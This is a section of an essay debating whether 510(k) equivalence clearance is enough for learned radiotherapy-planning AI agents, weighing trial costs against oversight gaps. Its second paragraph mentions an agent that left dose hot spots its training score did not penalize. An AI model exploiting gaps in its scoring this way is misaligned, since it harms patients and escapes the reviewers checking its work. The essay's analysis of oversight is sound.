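### Is equivalence enough for an agent that learned its behaviour?

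One argument for the 510(k) route is that staff can inspect, recalculate and measure the dose in the same way, whoever or whatever made the plan. Older optimizers also produce bad plans, and nobody demands a survival trial for every new version.

Such trials would often be impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in tumour control from 80% to 78%, researchers would need about 6,500 patients in each group. By the time they finished, the company would probably have replaced the product several times. RadOncAI also shows that a company can provide far better evidence for its product than the predicate device had.

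Critics can reply that a learned agent can fail differently from its predicate device even when both have the same intended use. Gao and colleagues' agent, for example, did worse on an unusual neck treatment and left hot spots that its score did not penalize. A predicate that was not trained using a score gives little guidance on where to look for such faults. The clearance may also rest on a physician's review that, in practice, catches only some of them.

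The disagreement depends largely on how much a reviewer can find out before treatment. For an agent that works through an established planning system, equivalence seems a reasonable starting point, provided the company reports results for individual patients, tests unusual anatomy and unachievable goals, and plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Those tests need hundreds of stored cases rather than thousands of new patients. The argument for equivalence is much weaker for ARCliDS, whose mistakes may not show until after treatment. Before it guides routine care, its makers should have to show in a prospective trial that patients do at least as well with its recommendations as without them.
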